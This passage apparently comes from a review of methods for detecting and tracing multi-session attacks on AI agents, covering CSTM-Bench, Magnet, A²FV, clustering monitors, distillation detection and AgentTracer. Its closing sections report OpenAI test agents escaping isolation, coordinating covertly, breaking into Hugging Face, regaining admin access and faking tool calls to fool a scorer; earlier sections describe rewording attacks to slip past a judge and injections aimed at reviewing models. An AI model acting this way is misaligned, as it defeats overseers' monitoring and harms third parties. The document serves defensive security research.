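To make the second split harder, Azarafrooz had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every session alone, then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reword the 113 attack-scenario sessions that the judge flagged. The rewriter had up to six attempts per session and had to keep concrete details such as file paths and web addresses. It got 90 of the 113 past the judge, often by presenting the request as authorised work. In 12 of the 26 attack scenarios, the judge no longer flagged any session. (The paper also gives this number as 14, but the judge still caught 14 scenarios, which leaves 12.)

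Three detectors used Claude Sonnet 4.6 but gave it different input:

| Input | Attacks caught, first split | Attacks caught, harder split | False alarms, easy harmless | False alarms, difficult harmless |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Memory of up to 50 fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

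The per-session judge and the full-log reader both lost about half their recall on the harder split. The log never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so missing text doesn't explain the full-log reader's drop. In six attacks, the per-session judge flagged at least one session, but the full-log reader judged the whole log to be safe. A few suspicious sessions can look like noise among dozens that seem authorised, which Azarafrooz calls *dilution*.

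The memory reduces dilution by filtering the messages first. A language model writes examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy, and software converts them to embeddings and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ (how they spread around the mean). A new message with embedding x gets the score

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

which is higher the less the message resembles the examples. Messages above a threshold enter the memory, and the model reads them in order, starting with the highest score. If the memory exceeds 50 entries, the software merges entries that are close together.

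The attack scenarios contain only 22 to 40 messages each, so the memory never reaches its limit of 50. The experiment therefore tests the filter, the ordering and a different prompt that Azarafrooz wrote for the memory's output. It doesn't show how much each contributed, or how well the memory would work after months of traffic.

Most of the memory's lead over the full log also comes from attacks with a session that looked suspicious by itself. In the 14 harder scenarios where the judge flagged such a session, the memory caught 13 attacks and the full log caught 8. In the 12 where no single session looked suspicious, which most need a detector that combines sessions, the memory caught only 6 and the full log caught 5.

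The samples are small. With 3 false alarms in 14 scenarios, the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from about 8% to 48%. The detector and the rewriter were also both Claude models, so the results may differ with other companies' models.

A model that reviews many sessions can also be attacked. In some CSTM-Bench scenarios, fragments that look harmless in separate sessions form an instruction to the reviewing model once software joins them in one log. In others, the attacker uses a final session to describe the earlier ones as an authorised drill and ask the reviewer to withdraw the alert. CSTM-Bench counts a withdrawal as a missed attack because the reviewer can't verify the claim.

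### Do prompts contain the best evidence?

Azarafrooz argues that detectors should inspect prompts, where the attacker's intention first appears, instead of relying on logs of what happened afterwards. The argument treats an attack as a chain,

G → P → E → L,

where G is the attacker's goal, P is the prompts, E is what the agent and its tools do, and L is the log. Each item depends on the earlier ones only through the item just before it. *Mutual information*, written I(X; Y), measures how much one quantity reveals about another. For such a chain, a theorem called the data processing inequality gives

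I(G; P) ≥ I(G; E) ≥ I(G; L).

If the chain is right, the log can't reveal more about the goal than the prompts do.

The chain is wrong for indirect prompt injection. In the staff-mailing example, the user gives the same instruction, to handle the morning's mail, whether or not an attacker has written to the company. If attacks occur on half of all mornings, independently of what the user writes, the prompt contains no information about whether there is an attack, so I(G; P) = 0. A record of the emails that the agent read could be enough to determine whether there was one, in which case I(G; E) = 1 bit. Counting emails and web pages as prompts would make the inequality hold, but the defender would then have to record tool results too.

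The chain can also fail when the user is the attacker and knows something the prompt leaves out. For example, a request to summarise a file called "notes" reveals little, but the result may show that the file contains passwords, which the user might already have known.

Even when the chain holds, the inequality describes the information available to an ideal detector, and real models may not use all of it. The memory in CSTM-Bench is a filtered copy of the log, so by the inequality it can't contain more information about the goal than the log does, yet the model did better with the memory than with the log. The inequality therefore doesn't settle what a practical detector should read. For injections, Pramod and colleagues' results favour reading the agent's actions over the content of the conversation.

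### Tracking what a user has obtained

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) argues against relying on prompts because an attacker can easily lie about the purpose of a request. It proposes tracking *capabilities*, the components a user has obtained and could combine into something harmful. The paper's detector, also called Magnet, came out in August 2026.

One experiment measured how much attackers gain from spreading out their requests. Experts divided two harmful objectives, a phishing kit and an improvised incendiary weapon, into subtasks. Nine models received the subtasks in three ways, with 20 runs for each combination of model, objective and delivery method. A run counted as a success if the results met at least half the items on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when one prompt contained everything, 26% when the subtasks came one after another in a single conversation,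 and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. However, spreading out the requests made little difference for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

Magnet starts from a list of capabilities that experts consider necessary for each type of attack. A language model reads the agent's outputs in a session and marks each capability 1 if the user obtained it and 0 otherwise. Software then combines the sessions with a *bitwise OR*, which marks a capability 1 if it was marked 1 in any session.

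Here is an invented example with four components of a phishing campaign:

| | Address list | Message text | Reply page | Bulk sending |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Session 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Session 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Combined** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **1** |

The combined record is 1000 OR 0100 OR 1001 = 1101. The user has three of the four components, so a threshold of 75% would trigger an alert after the third session. Neither the second address list nor a session with none of the components changes the record.

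A record that never shrinks also accumulates evidence against honest users. Suppose, for illustration, that an office manager has a 1% chance of obtaining each component in any session, independently of the others. The manager's chance of having obtained at least three of the four components is 0.3% after 10 sessions but 53% after 100. Deleting old entries would reduce these false alarms but, like AScope's decay, would help an attacker who can wait. Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions to attacks barely affected their detectors, but they didn't follow honest users over long periods.

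On 336 scenarios, the results were:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each session alone | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | 95.5% | 84.0% |

The precision given for Magnet is calculated from its recall and F1. The compressed history consists of the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of the attack components, and a model gives one verdict on all of them. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 168 attacks, of which Magnet would have caught 126 and the compressed history 121. Combining sessions clearly helped, but a difference of five attacks is weak evidence that Magnet combines them better than the compressed history does.

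Isak and Dressman also tried flooding the history with copies of one malicious session, using a sample of 100 attacks:

| Copies | Recall, compressed history | Recall, Magnet |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

The compressed history tied at 5 copies and did better at 15. Its sharp drop at 20 makes sense because 20 copies of one message can take up all 20 places. Magnet's recall varied by 11 points even though repeating a 1 can't change the result of an OR, so the variation must come from the model that marks the capabilities or from chance.

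These results may not apply to the memory in CSTM-Bench, although Isak and Dressman cite it as the source of their compressed design. That memory holds up to 50 entries and selects messages that depart from the agent's policy. When it is full, it merges similar entries, so copies of a message would tend to merge with each other before displacing anything else.

### Intent or capability

The harder split of CSTM-Bench supports Isak and Dressman's doubts about stated intent. In that split, a rewriter changed the explanations but kept the file paths and web addresses, and two detectors' recall fell by about half. An attacker evading a detector that tracks capabilities has to disguise the results as well as the explanation, which is probably harder.

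However, capabilities don't show whether someone has a legitimate use for them. Magnet would produce much the same record for a criminal as for a security team running a phishing exercise, and only evidence of authorisation would distinguish the two.

The labels in the test data also favour Magnet. Some of the scenarios labelled harmless are failed attacks, in which the user tried to get the components but didn't get enough of them. A detector of bad intent would be right to flag these users, but each flag would count as a false alarm. This can't have made much difference to the comparison, because the percentages imply only seven false alarms for the compressed history and six for Magnet.

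Tracking capabilities by user can also implicate the victim of an indirect prompt injection. In the staff mailing, the addresses and the outgoing messages would both count against the company's own account. Isak and Dressman accept that a detector also needs to know whether instructions came from a trusted source. They propose keeping intent, trust and capability as separate signals so that each organisation can decide how to combine them.

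Magnet's other weakness is that it relies on a list of capabilities. Someone has to work out how an attack divides into components before Magnet can detect it, and Pramod and colleagues point out that nobody can know every harmful goal in advance. In the experiments, experts had already divided up the target attacks, so recall on unfamiliar attacks would probably be lower.

For known decomposition attacks, capabilities are a good reason to open a review. The reviewer then needs to find out what the user had permission to do, without taking the user's explanation as proof.

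### Tool patterns and writing style

Magnet needs a user ID to know which sessions to combine. An attacker may not have a user ID if the attack reaches a company through a code review, a support ticket and a shared document, each handled by a different team's agent. Park and colleagues studied this situation in July 2026, using records from a shared proxy.

Their method, A²FV, gives each pair of sessions a score:

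K = 0.6 × tool similarity + 0 × timing similarity + 0.4 × style similarity.

Tool similarity compares sequences of up to three calls, including whether each call succeeded and what the agent tried after a failure. Style similarity compares sequences of three to five characters in the prompts, which can capture habits of punctuation and phrasing. The researchers chose the weights by trying different combinations on labelled data, but equal weights for tools and style worked about as well.

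On a set of 2,000 mostly artificial sessions, A²FV had an AUC of 0.82 at detecting whether two sessions came from the same campaign. Comparing the two sessions' suspicion scores from existing detectors gave an AUC of at most 0.52, because two sessions can be equally suspicious without being related. An adapted version of MAScope, the forerunner of AScope, scored 0.50 because it follows connections between agents and there were none in this set.

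The 0.82 was measured only on sessions that belonged to campaigns, and finding a campaign in ordinary traffic is much harder. Of the 1,999,000 pairs in the dataset, 1,728 consisted of two sessions from the same campaign. Of the 20 highest-scoring pairs, 2 were correct. That is over 100 times better than picking at random, but an analyst would have to look into 18 false leads.

Style can also link the wrong people. In a further test, each attacker wrote in two styles, and several attackers shared each style. The researchers checked whether pairs by the same attacker in different styles scored higher than pairs by different attackers in the same style. The AUC was 0.60 for the full method, 0.69 for tools alone and 0.27 for style alone, which means that style alone usually gave the higher score to the pair by different attackers.

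Timing got no weight because it didn't help on this dataset. The timing features measure a session's length and the gaps between its calls, but not when different sessions took place. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), coordinated timing across accounts was part of the evidence in a real investigation. Operators should therefore test timing on their own traffic before discarding it.

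### Clustering requests from many accounts

In May 2026, Brown and colleagues built a monitor that links requests by topic, regardless of which accounts sent them. It runs as requests arrive, so it can refuse one before an attack is complete.

An ordinary monitor first scores each request from 0 to 1 using only that request's context. Software then converts the context into an embedding e and compares it with the centre c of each cluster of earlier requests. The closest cluster is the one with the largest product e · c. If that product is below a set value, the request starts a new cluster.

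Each cluster keeps its suspicious contexts, without duplicates. When a new request looks suspicious, or when enough evidence has built up in its cluster, a second language model reads the most suspicious contexts together and decides whether to refuse the request.

For example, suppose the ordinary monitor refuses only requests that score at least 0.8, and a cluster goes to the second model when its three highest scores total at least 1.2 (both thresholds are invented). Three accounts each send one request, and the requests score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.45. The monitor would allow each request on its own, but if all three are in the same cluster, their total of 1.35 sends them to the second model.

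Comparing a request with cluster centres takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier transcript. The monitor added very little delay for about 99% of traffic.

For the test attack, one model divided security exercises among agents with separate contexts and described each part as ordinary engineering work. Brown and colleagues mixed this traffic with harmless coding and web sessions:

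| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The ordinary monitor did better here than in the team's first experiment, where it scored 20%, perhaps because refusing any one harmful request counted as catching the whole campaign. The clustering monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and attacks on a real service would be much rarer than 1 conversation in 100.

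With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the clustering monitor also cut the researchers' measure of slow detections by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. The measure counts a missed attack as detected at its last step, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. This setting also led to refusals in 4.3% of harmless conversations.

Six people with access to the monitor's scores and clusters then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that changing file names or vocabulary could spread one attack across neighbouring clusters, so the monitor now gathers evidence from several related clusters. Ambiguous contexts had also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms, so the researchers changed how the monitor selects its evidence.

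The exercise showed that the monitor also helps against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The testers often reused variations of a prompt under new user IDs, and these variations ended up close together. But Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who works hard enough at disguising the tasks can still complete part of an attack.

### When honest users look coordinated

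Requests in the same cluster may come from people who have never met. Students with the same homework ask similar questions, and a company's scripts may send nearly identical prompts from several accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies how much this similarity limits a detector that has only the text of the requests. It covers *distillation* campaigns, in which someone collects a model's answers to train another model.

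Suppose that an honest group whose requests look exactly like the campaign's is active in a share π of weeks. If a detector catches the campaign with probability β, it also flags the honest group with probability β. It therefore raises a false alarm in at least πβ of the weeks without a campaign. If the operator accepts false alarms in at most a share α of those weeks, then

πβ ≤ α, so β ≤ α/π.

If the false-alarm rate α is capped at 1% and an honest group is active in 20% of weeks, no detector can catch the campaign more than 5% of the time. Better text analysis can't raise this limit, because the campaign's texts are the same as the honest group's.

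Khilar added campaigns of 50 accounts to records of real chat traffic. Over 17 test weeks, the most robust detector caught essentially every campaign that used prompts from a mathematics dataset, with about 2% false alarms. But it was just as likely to flag a simulated honest team that was using 10 accounts to test the model on mathematics problems.

Attackers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, far more than on a real service. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms under control. A campaign could also hide by growing slowly during the weeks when the detector was learning what normal traffic looks like. This cut the best detector's success rate from 98% to 32%.

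The text was much more useful when other evidence had already identified some of the accounts. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method found 96% to 100% of all its accounts. This result is optimistic because Khilar set the thresholds on the test data and assumed the campaign's size was known. Still, it suggests that operators should use similar requests to find more accounts once they have good reason to link some.

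### Choosing what identifies an attacker

The Anthropic investigation shows what other evidence a provider may have. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which generated over 16 million exchanges. It linked the activity through IP addresses, request details, technical infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. In one campaign, accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times.

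Legitimate users can share any of these identifiers with attackers. Anthropic described a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A provider that links everything in such a network may attribute one customer's requests to another. Banning the accounts also cuts off people who had nothing to do with the distillation, although the provider may still want to do so because the accounts are fraudulent.

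Every identifier has a way around it and a group of people whom it may link wrongly:

| Identifier | How an attacker can avoid it | Who may be linked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Open more accounts | People who share a login |
| IP address | Use proxies | People in one office |
| Payment method | Use several cards | Staff on a company card |
| Topic | Change the vocabulary | Students with the same assignment |
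| Tool pattern | Vary the steps | Colleagues with the same routine |
| Writing style | Have a model rewrite the prompts | People who use the same template |

Combining identifiers helps if their errors are independent. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing an IP address and a 1 in 100 chance of working on the same topic. If the two are independent, only 1 unrelated pair in 100,000 will match on both. But colleagues often share an office, a company card and a project, so accounts that match on several identifiers may just belong to people who work together. Operators should measure how often they falsely link accounts on real teams instead of multiplying these probabilities.

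Resellers can make even good identifiers useless. If an attacker's accounts forward real customers' requests, those requests may look just like ordinary traffic because real customers wrote them. Khilar considers this the hardest case but didn't simulate it. The accounts might still be detectable if they mix many people's conversations or forward only the most valuable requests.

Linking sessions also requires keeping information about people who have done nothing wrong. The clustering monitor may show a language model one user's conversation while it judges another user's request. Khilar warns that pooling users' requests can leak information. For instance, a user might learn about other people's activity by checking which of their own requests the monitor refuses.

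Writing style is especially sensitive because it can identify a person across accounts they meant to keep separate. Park and colleagues recommend restricting access to style data, keeping it only briefly and not matching it across customers without explicit rules. They also want analysts to review A²FV's links before anyone acts on them, which seems right because 18 of its top 20 pairs were wrong.

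Deleting the prompts protects privacy but makes linking less accurate. Without prompts, A²FV's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.78 on the main dataset. In two smaller tests with real agent software, it fell from 0.70 to 0.58 and from 0.66 to 0.56, and both of those lower scores are not much better than guessing. An operator could keep the fingerprints and delete the prompts, but hashed fingerprints can still reveal writing habits, so they need an expiry date too, which limits how far apart two sessions can be and still be linked.

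## Reconstructing the attack after an alarm

An alarm usually points to one event, often the last one in the attack. In the staff mailing, the alarm might be an employee's report of a phishing message from the company's own Gmail. An investigator then has to work out where the attack entered, which steps belonged to it, which agents it touched and what the company must undo. The company can't unsend the messages, but it can warn the staff, delete the original email before an agent reads it again, and check whether the planning agent saved anything from that email.

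### Tracing an attack on a software release

Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a tool that reconstructs indirect prompt injections from an agent's log. In their main example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a GitHub repository. The release page contains a planted instruction, which the agent follows while also doing the user's job. The log might look like this (the order of the legitimate calls is illustrative):

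| Call | Action | Whose purpose it serves |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Open the release page | The user's |
| 2 | Register a new login key for the repository | The attacker's |
| 3 | Download the release | The user's |
| 4 | Read received emails | The attacker's |
| 5 | Verify the GitHub account | The attacker's |
| 6 | Upload the release | The user's |
| 7 | Clear the agent's working memory | The attacker's |

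If the alarm comes from call 7, an investigator who looks no further might restore the agent's memory and close the case, leaving the attacker with a working key. If the investigator also finds call 2, the company will know to revoke the key and check what happened in the repository while the key was valid.

AgentTracer first shortens the log. It looks for calls that match the alarm's action and target, starting with the most recent. For each match, it goes back to the nearest earlier user request and keeps only the part of the log in between. It stops once it has reconstructed a complete attack. It also drops failed calls, since they can't be completed steps of the attack.

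Next, AgentTracer links calls by the decisions behind them. Many agents write some reasoning before each call. A language model reads this reasoning and extracts the information the agent relied on, the action it intended and the result it expected. AgentTracer matches each decision to a call that ran, then draws an arrow from the information to the result. For example, if the agent wrote that it was registering the key because the release page required one, the arrow leads from the page to the key. If it then opened the mailbox to look for a message about the key, another arrow leads from the key to the emails.

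AgentTracer then marks the calls that the user didn't authorise. To do this, it expands the request into a specification, using a knowledge base that covers 11 kinds of operation, such as reading, sending and deleting. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to summarise a payroll file if the total exceeds $1 million, and to send only the summary to an external auditor. The knowledge base adds finding and reading the file, which the user didn't mention but the job requires. A call can fall outside the specification in three ways:

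| Check | A call that would fail it |
|---|---|
| Action | Deleting the payroll file |
| Target | Sending the summary to someone other than the auditor |
| Constraint | Sending the summary when the total is $900,000 |

Finally, AgentTracer starts from the alarm and follows the arrows backwards through unauthorised calls only. If the path begins at outside content, such as the release page, AgentTracer reports that content as the source and the log line where the agent retrieved it as the entry point. Otherwise, AgentTracer doesn't attribute the event to an injection.

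### Calls that share no data

A provenance graph connects events through the data they share. The calls that read the mailbox and clear the memory take no parameters, so neither contains the new key or any text from the release page. A graph built from matching values therefore cannot connect them, but the agent's reasoning shows how they are related.

Another approach is to remove a piece of text from the agent's context and test whether the agent still makes the suspicious call. This can identify the release page as a cause. But the agent's legitimate work may also have influenced the call, so the test can identify several possible causes.

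Yao and colleagues compared AgentTracer with seven alternatives on 100 attacks. Four of the eight results show the main differences:

| Method | Entry point correct | Attack calls recovered | Recovered calls that belong to the attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, a general coding agent | 70% | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| NeuroTaint | 40% | 48.0% | 91.4% |
| AgentArmor | 76% | 94.1% | 53.6% |
| AgentTracer | 94% | 88.1% | 93.2% |

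The researchers criticise graph methods such as AgentArmor for producing incomplete attack chains, yet AgentArmor recovered more of the attack than AgentTracer did. Nearly half the calls AgentArmor returned were unrelated to the attack, though. That may be acceptable to an investigator who has time to check each call and mainly fears missing part of the attack. The researchers had to rebuild some of the competing tools from published descriptions, so the originals might do better.

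### How much the accuracy figures show

In the main test, Yao and colleagues mixed 300 successful attacks from each of two benchmarks with five months of ordinary Codex logs, which contained 1,800 user requests and 9,000 tool calls. On average, AgentTracer located the entry point in 94.17% of attacks. It recovered 90.25% of the attack's calls, with a path precision (the share of recovered calls that belonged to the attack) of 93.56%.

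An average attack had about three calls, so background calls outnumbered attack calls by roughly 3,000 to 1. The alarm makes the search easier by identifying what AgentTracer should look for, and the first cut removes nearly all the background. In a separate test on 100 attacks, a language model chose the relevant parts from the full history instead. Accuracy at finding the entry point fell only from 91% to 89%, but the analysis took 31% longer.

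The user's own calls are a bigger problem because they are mixed in with the attacker's. When the researchers linked calls by their order in the log instead of by the agent's reasoning, accuracy at finding the entry point fell from 91% to 74%, and the share of attack calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%. The specification also matters, since accuracy fell to 64% when a language model judged each call directly against the user's words.

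Every call counts equally toward the 90% recovery rate. Missing the call that cleared the memory would do little harm, but missing the one that registered the key would leave the attacker with access.

The tests also don't show how often AgentTracer would attribute an agent's own mistake to an attacker. On 100 logs without an injection, the researchers tested only the marking step, which wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links (3.5%). Another 25 links did depart from the user's request, though no attacker was involved. If an agent misread a harmless web page and did something the user hadn't asked for, the path would start at outside content, so AgentTracer's rules would classify it as an injection.

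### When the log or the reasoning is wrong

AgentTracer needs the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tool records, and assumes that the attacker can't alter any of them. A gap in the log can break the reconstructed attack path, and so can a malicious script, unless operating-system records show what the script did, as Yao and colleagues suggest.

Relying on the agent's reasoning is riskier. Some vendors don't reveal it, and what an agent writes may not be the real reason for its action. AgentTracer checks that each decision matches a call that ran, which confirms the action but not the reason for it. If the agent wrote that it was clearing its memory to tidy up after the upload, AgentTracer would link call 7 to the upload instead of to the attacker's earlier calls. It could still mark the call as unauthorised, but the path would no longer lead back to the release page, so AgentTracer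 might classify the attack as the agent's mistake.

The specification can also permit an attack. If a user says "pay the bill in this file", AgentTracer lets the file supply the recipient and the amount, so paying a forged bill would involve no unauthorised call to trace.

### Attacks that began earlier or in another agent

Cutting the log at the nearest user request works only if the attack began after that request. Suppose an agent reads a malicious email on Monday and saves its instruction as a note in long-term memory. On Tuesday the user asks for something unrelated, and the agent reads the note and follows it. AgentTracer's extract would start with Tuesday's request, so it would leave out the email. The path would end at the note, which might not count as outside content.

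The same thing could happen within one long conversation if the agent reads a planted instruction during one request and acts on it during the next.

Yao and colleagues propose searching the older logs for the call that created the note, building a second graph for that call's session, and joining the two graphs at the note. In a trial on 45 attacks that spanned sessions, AgentTracer found the entry point more than 85% of the time. They left the trial out of their main results because the sample was too small and covered too few situations.

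Handoffs cause a similar problem. In the staff mailing, an investigator might run AgentTracer on the data agent's log. The nearest request in that log is the planning agent's brief to look up the staff's addresses. The lookup matches the brief exactly, so AgentTracer would find nothing wrong.

To avoid this, the investigator has to follow the parent identifiers up to the job the company originally authorised, then build one graph for all three agents. Yao and colleagues don't report testing this. AScope covers several agents, but it often recovered only part of an attack.

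### Finding the agent that made a mistake

Related research on *failure attribution* studies agents that fail at a task when no attacker is involved. An attribution method is given the log of a failed run and has to find the earliest step whose error caused the failure, according to *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). *Step accuracy* is the share of runs in which the method picks the exact step. *Agent accuracy* is the share in which it picks the right agent, even if it picks the wrong step.

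*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes Who&When, a widely used dataset of 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems that used GPT-4o. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple baseline in which a language model reads the log step by step. With three models, the baseline named the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step of the error in 22% to 27%, and it came within three steps of the error in about 60%. This could help an investigator decide where to start reading, but it isn't reliable enough to establish which agent was responsible.

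Newer work tries to improve both the methods and the labels. One group trained AgenTracer (spelled with one "t"), an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 2,500 labelled failures. A larger dataset, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks. *ReCast* (2026) reports that these were made by inserting an error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The inserted error is therefore known to have caused the failure, although artificial errors may differ from natural ones.

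Test conditions also matter. *BLADE* (2026) removes information that would reveal where the dataset's creators inserted the error, and withholds the correct answer to the task, which a real investigator often wouldn't have. Some failures have more than one reasonable explanation, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps to count as causes.

Even a perfect method for attributing failures wouldn't answer all of a security investigator's questions, and a decomposition attack may contain no error for it to find. In the software example, the agent uploads the release as requested, so the job succeeds by the user's measure. The agent is also correct to open the release page. Its error is registering the key, but the investigator also needs to find the page, or other agents may read it.

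An attacker also has a reason to mislead the investigator, unlike an agent that makes an honest mistake. So AgentTracer's 94% and the baseline's 22% to 27% are results on different tasks, and the gap between them doesn't show that attacks are easier to trace than failures.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with tasks that were supposed to stay inside isolated environments, and some tasks were impossible. The agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software repository, then worked together to trick the system they thought would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

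Hugging Face had to investigate without access to the attacking agents' messages or reasoning. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events, which the company analysed with its own AI agents. These agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's later explanation that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the successful path.

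AgentTracer's rule of dropping failed calls would have removed much of this noise. But failed attempts can show which credentials the attacker holds and which systems to check next, so an investigator should set them aside without deleting them.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safety filters blocked the requests for containing real attack material, which caused an unexpected delay. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

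When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its systems on 19 July and initially saw no connection to the Hugging Face attack. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. Each company had half of the trace, and the two companies connected the halves by comparing these details directly.

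### Earlier alarms and leftover access

OpenAI had come close to discovering the problem before the break-in. An alert on 27 June led responders to a test in which agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity made the repository unavailable, responders found that agents had gained administrator access. They took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used.

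But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know the message board existed or why it mattered, OpenAI says. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents had built a new message board by the end of 8 July. The response had addressed how the agents got in, but not the cooperation between agents that were supposed to be isolated.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found secret keys that earlier agents had left in the repository's storage, and used them to regain administrator access. A log of that test alone might show the agents finding the keys, but not how the keys got there. This is the same difficulty as with the note planted on Monday, except that here the source was another group of agents.

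An attack like this can leave many changes to undo. Within hours on 20 July, responders had shut down six workloads that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. They also began rebuilding the affected systems, because investigators can't be sure they have found every change.

### Working out what 1,200 agents did

OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' side of the attack. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

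The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The team could not read them all, so it delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided.

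The team could estimate how much was missing because it had two separate records. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. In an early collection of about 285 transcripts, they found the author of only 3 of the 15 messages related to the attack. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that this collection held about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had assembled it by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that could miss agents that organised others or shared information.

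OpenAI then supplied a broader collection, including, for two models, every transcript that mentioned the board's location. This time, the search found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of six more. METR concluded that the agents in the collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, although the transcripts had gaps and recorded slightly over 90% of it. The check can't detect agents that never used this board, and some did communicate elsewhere.

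The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The team looked for places where an agent had seen the current time, such as in command output, and estimated the times in between. When they hid known times and predicted them, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of predictions were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. However, the known times tended to cluster, which made the test easier.

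### Establishing who gave the orders

To identify the agents' roles, the researchers traced each message to the agents that wrote and read it. This revealed links between agents that no single transcript contained. They then used language models to classify the messages, for example as assignments or questions, and to describe the work each message belonged to.

One agent stood out as a coordinator. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods, and agents that received them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received an assignment that led back to this coordinator. The analysis identified 11 agents as the main organisers of the Hugging Face attack, and the coordinator was not among them.

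Names on the board were useful but unreliable evidence. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE" meant a stage of a project, then learned that it was part of an agent's name. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents later signed their messages cryptographically, but only 429 messages had signatures by 13 July. The researchers weren't confident that a name usually referred to a single agent until they had enough transcripts to check.

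In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for Cisco's Talos security group, Fetterman (2026) also recommends looking at how agents label themselves, because the labels can reveal how they divided the work. Another sign is bursts of activity separated by pauses while the agents reason. Fetterman considers the wider activity of OpenAI's agents in 2026 "fully traceable through public records" because they relied on public internet services.

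That claim is too strong if it includes how the agents organised themselves, because the analysis of roles depended on METR's two main sources, which were both internal to OpenAI. Fetterman also expects deliberate attackers to use their own infrastructure, which would leave fewer public traces.

### What stayed uncertain

Some of the agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. They did this to fool the automated scorer, and every case the researchers found was a small, obvious test. But the search missed some known examples, and subtler fakes would have been harder to detect. Tools such as AgentTracer, which rely on an accurate log, would treat a faked call as real.

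The AI analysts also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. For example, one described a malicious code change without making clear that the agent had disguised it as harmless. The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately given a misleading account.

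OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events through 13 July, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. The researchers also couldn't run experiments on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down.

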